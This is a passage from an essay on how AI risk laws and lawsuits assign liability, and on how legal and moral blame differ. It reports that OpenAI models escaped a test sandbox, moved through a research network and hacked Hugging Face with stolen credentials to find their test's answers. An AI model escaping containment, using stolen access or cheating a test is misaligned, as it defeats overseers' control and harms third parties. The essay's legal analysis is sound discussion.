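Regulators can require precautions instead of waiting for an accident. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers of advanced AI to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. An incident counts as catastrophic under the law if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A developer that violates the law can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, even if no harm has occurred.

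SB 53 also requires developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, but that duty depends more on whether harm occurs. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running when its models escaped in July 2026. This gap is unfortunate because a near miss is often the best evidence about a risk.

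New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027 on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice for these companies lists loss of control among the risks they should assess. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

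All three laws treat failing to manage a risk as a breach in itself, but none sets a limit on how large a risk of replacing humanity a company may impose. A company that carefully documented a 10% risk could comply with a duty to publish its assessment, though a European regulator might well find that it hadn't done enough to reduce the risk. A $1 million penalty is also a very weak deterrent against an expected loss of hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

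### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from hacking and confined them to a sandbox, an environment meant to have no route to the open internet. KQED reports that the models found an unknown flaw in the one service connecting the sandbox to the outside, moved through OpenAI's research network and got online. By OpenAI's account, they reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test and broke into it with the help of stolen credentials.

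On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaping agents in the weeks before the attack, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI had also told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

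The foreseeability claim is close to the evidence-relative standard, since it concerns what OpenAI had reason to expect before July. A judge assessing it will have to guard against hindsight bias. The earlier escapes would be much better evidence than the attack, if the state can prove that OpenAI knew or should have known about them at the time.

OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. In The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman complains that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. A driver who hits a pedestrian could make the same complaint about other drivers. If other labs behave the same way, that is a good reason to investigate them, but it doesn't make OpenAI's conduct any safer.

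The state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, partly for misleading the public about safety, and of creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a whole community shares. It doesn't have to prove negligence towards a particular victim. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, but it could count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled. By early December 2026, no court had ruled on the claims.

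A few days earlier, four nonprofit groups had filed a broader suit in the same court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the industry's warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". Using the warnings this way gives executives a reason to stop publishing their estimates. This suit comes much closer to challenging pure risk, but the nonprofits may struggle to get a hearing, because private parties suing under that California law must show that they have lost money or property.

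### Companies and individual researchers

Almost all of this liability falls on companies. SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose their duties on developers, and the AI Act imposes its duties on providers. California's complaint names two OpenAI entities but no individual researcher, though it also lists "Does 1–100", a placeholder for defendants the state may identify later.

Chief executives are more exposed to liability. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI on ten counts, including gross negligence, over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to its users (National Law Review, 2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants the court to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable for "reckless and willful" conduct.

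An ordinary engineer can in principle be liable for their own negligence, but victims rarely have a reason to sue the engineer, because the employer usually has to pay for harm its employees cause at work and has more money. The crime of reckless endangerment applies to individuals, but a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person consciously took an unjustifiable risk. That would be hard, because experts' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of thousands and the defendant would be one of hundreds of contributors.

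### Why legal and moral blame can differ

The law sometimes makes people pay without blaming them. Simons notes that under strict liability someone can owe compensation even if they should not have acted differently. If Trout's proposal became law, a company that had taken every reasonable precaution would still have to pay for a serious accident, but that would not show whether its engineers deserved blame.

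People can also deserve blame without being legally liable. Courts shouldn't punish someone for an act that wasn't a crime when they did it, even if it was plainly wrong. Courts also need proof that strangers can check, while a researcher's friends may already know what the researcher believed. And a state that investigated everyone's private estimates of risk to punish reckless thoughts would be frightening. These are good reasons to limit the use of state power, but they don't apply to a person who merely thinks less of the lucky researcher.

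Harsher sentences for recklessness that causes harm are therefore weak evidence for moral luck. Legislators might believe that people who cause harm are more blameworthy, but they might also want to recognize what victims have suffered, or to save prosecutors' time for cases that someone has reported. Tort law's requirement of damage has even less to do with blame. The workers with asbestos plaques lost their case even though their employers had been negligent.
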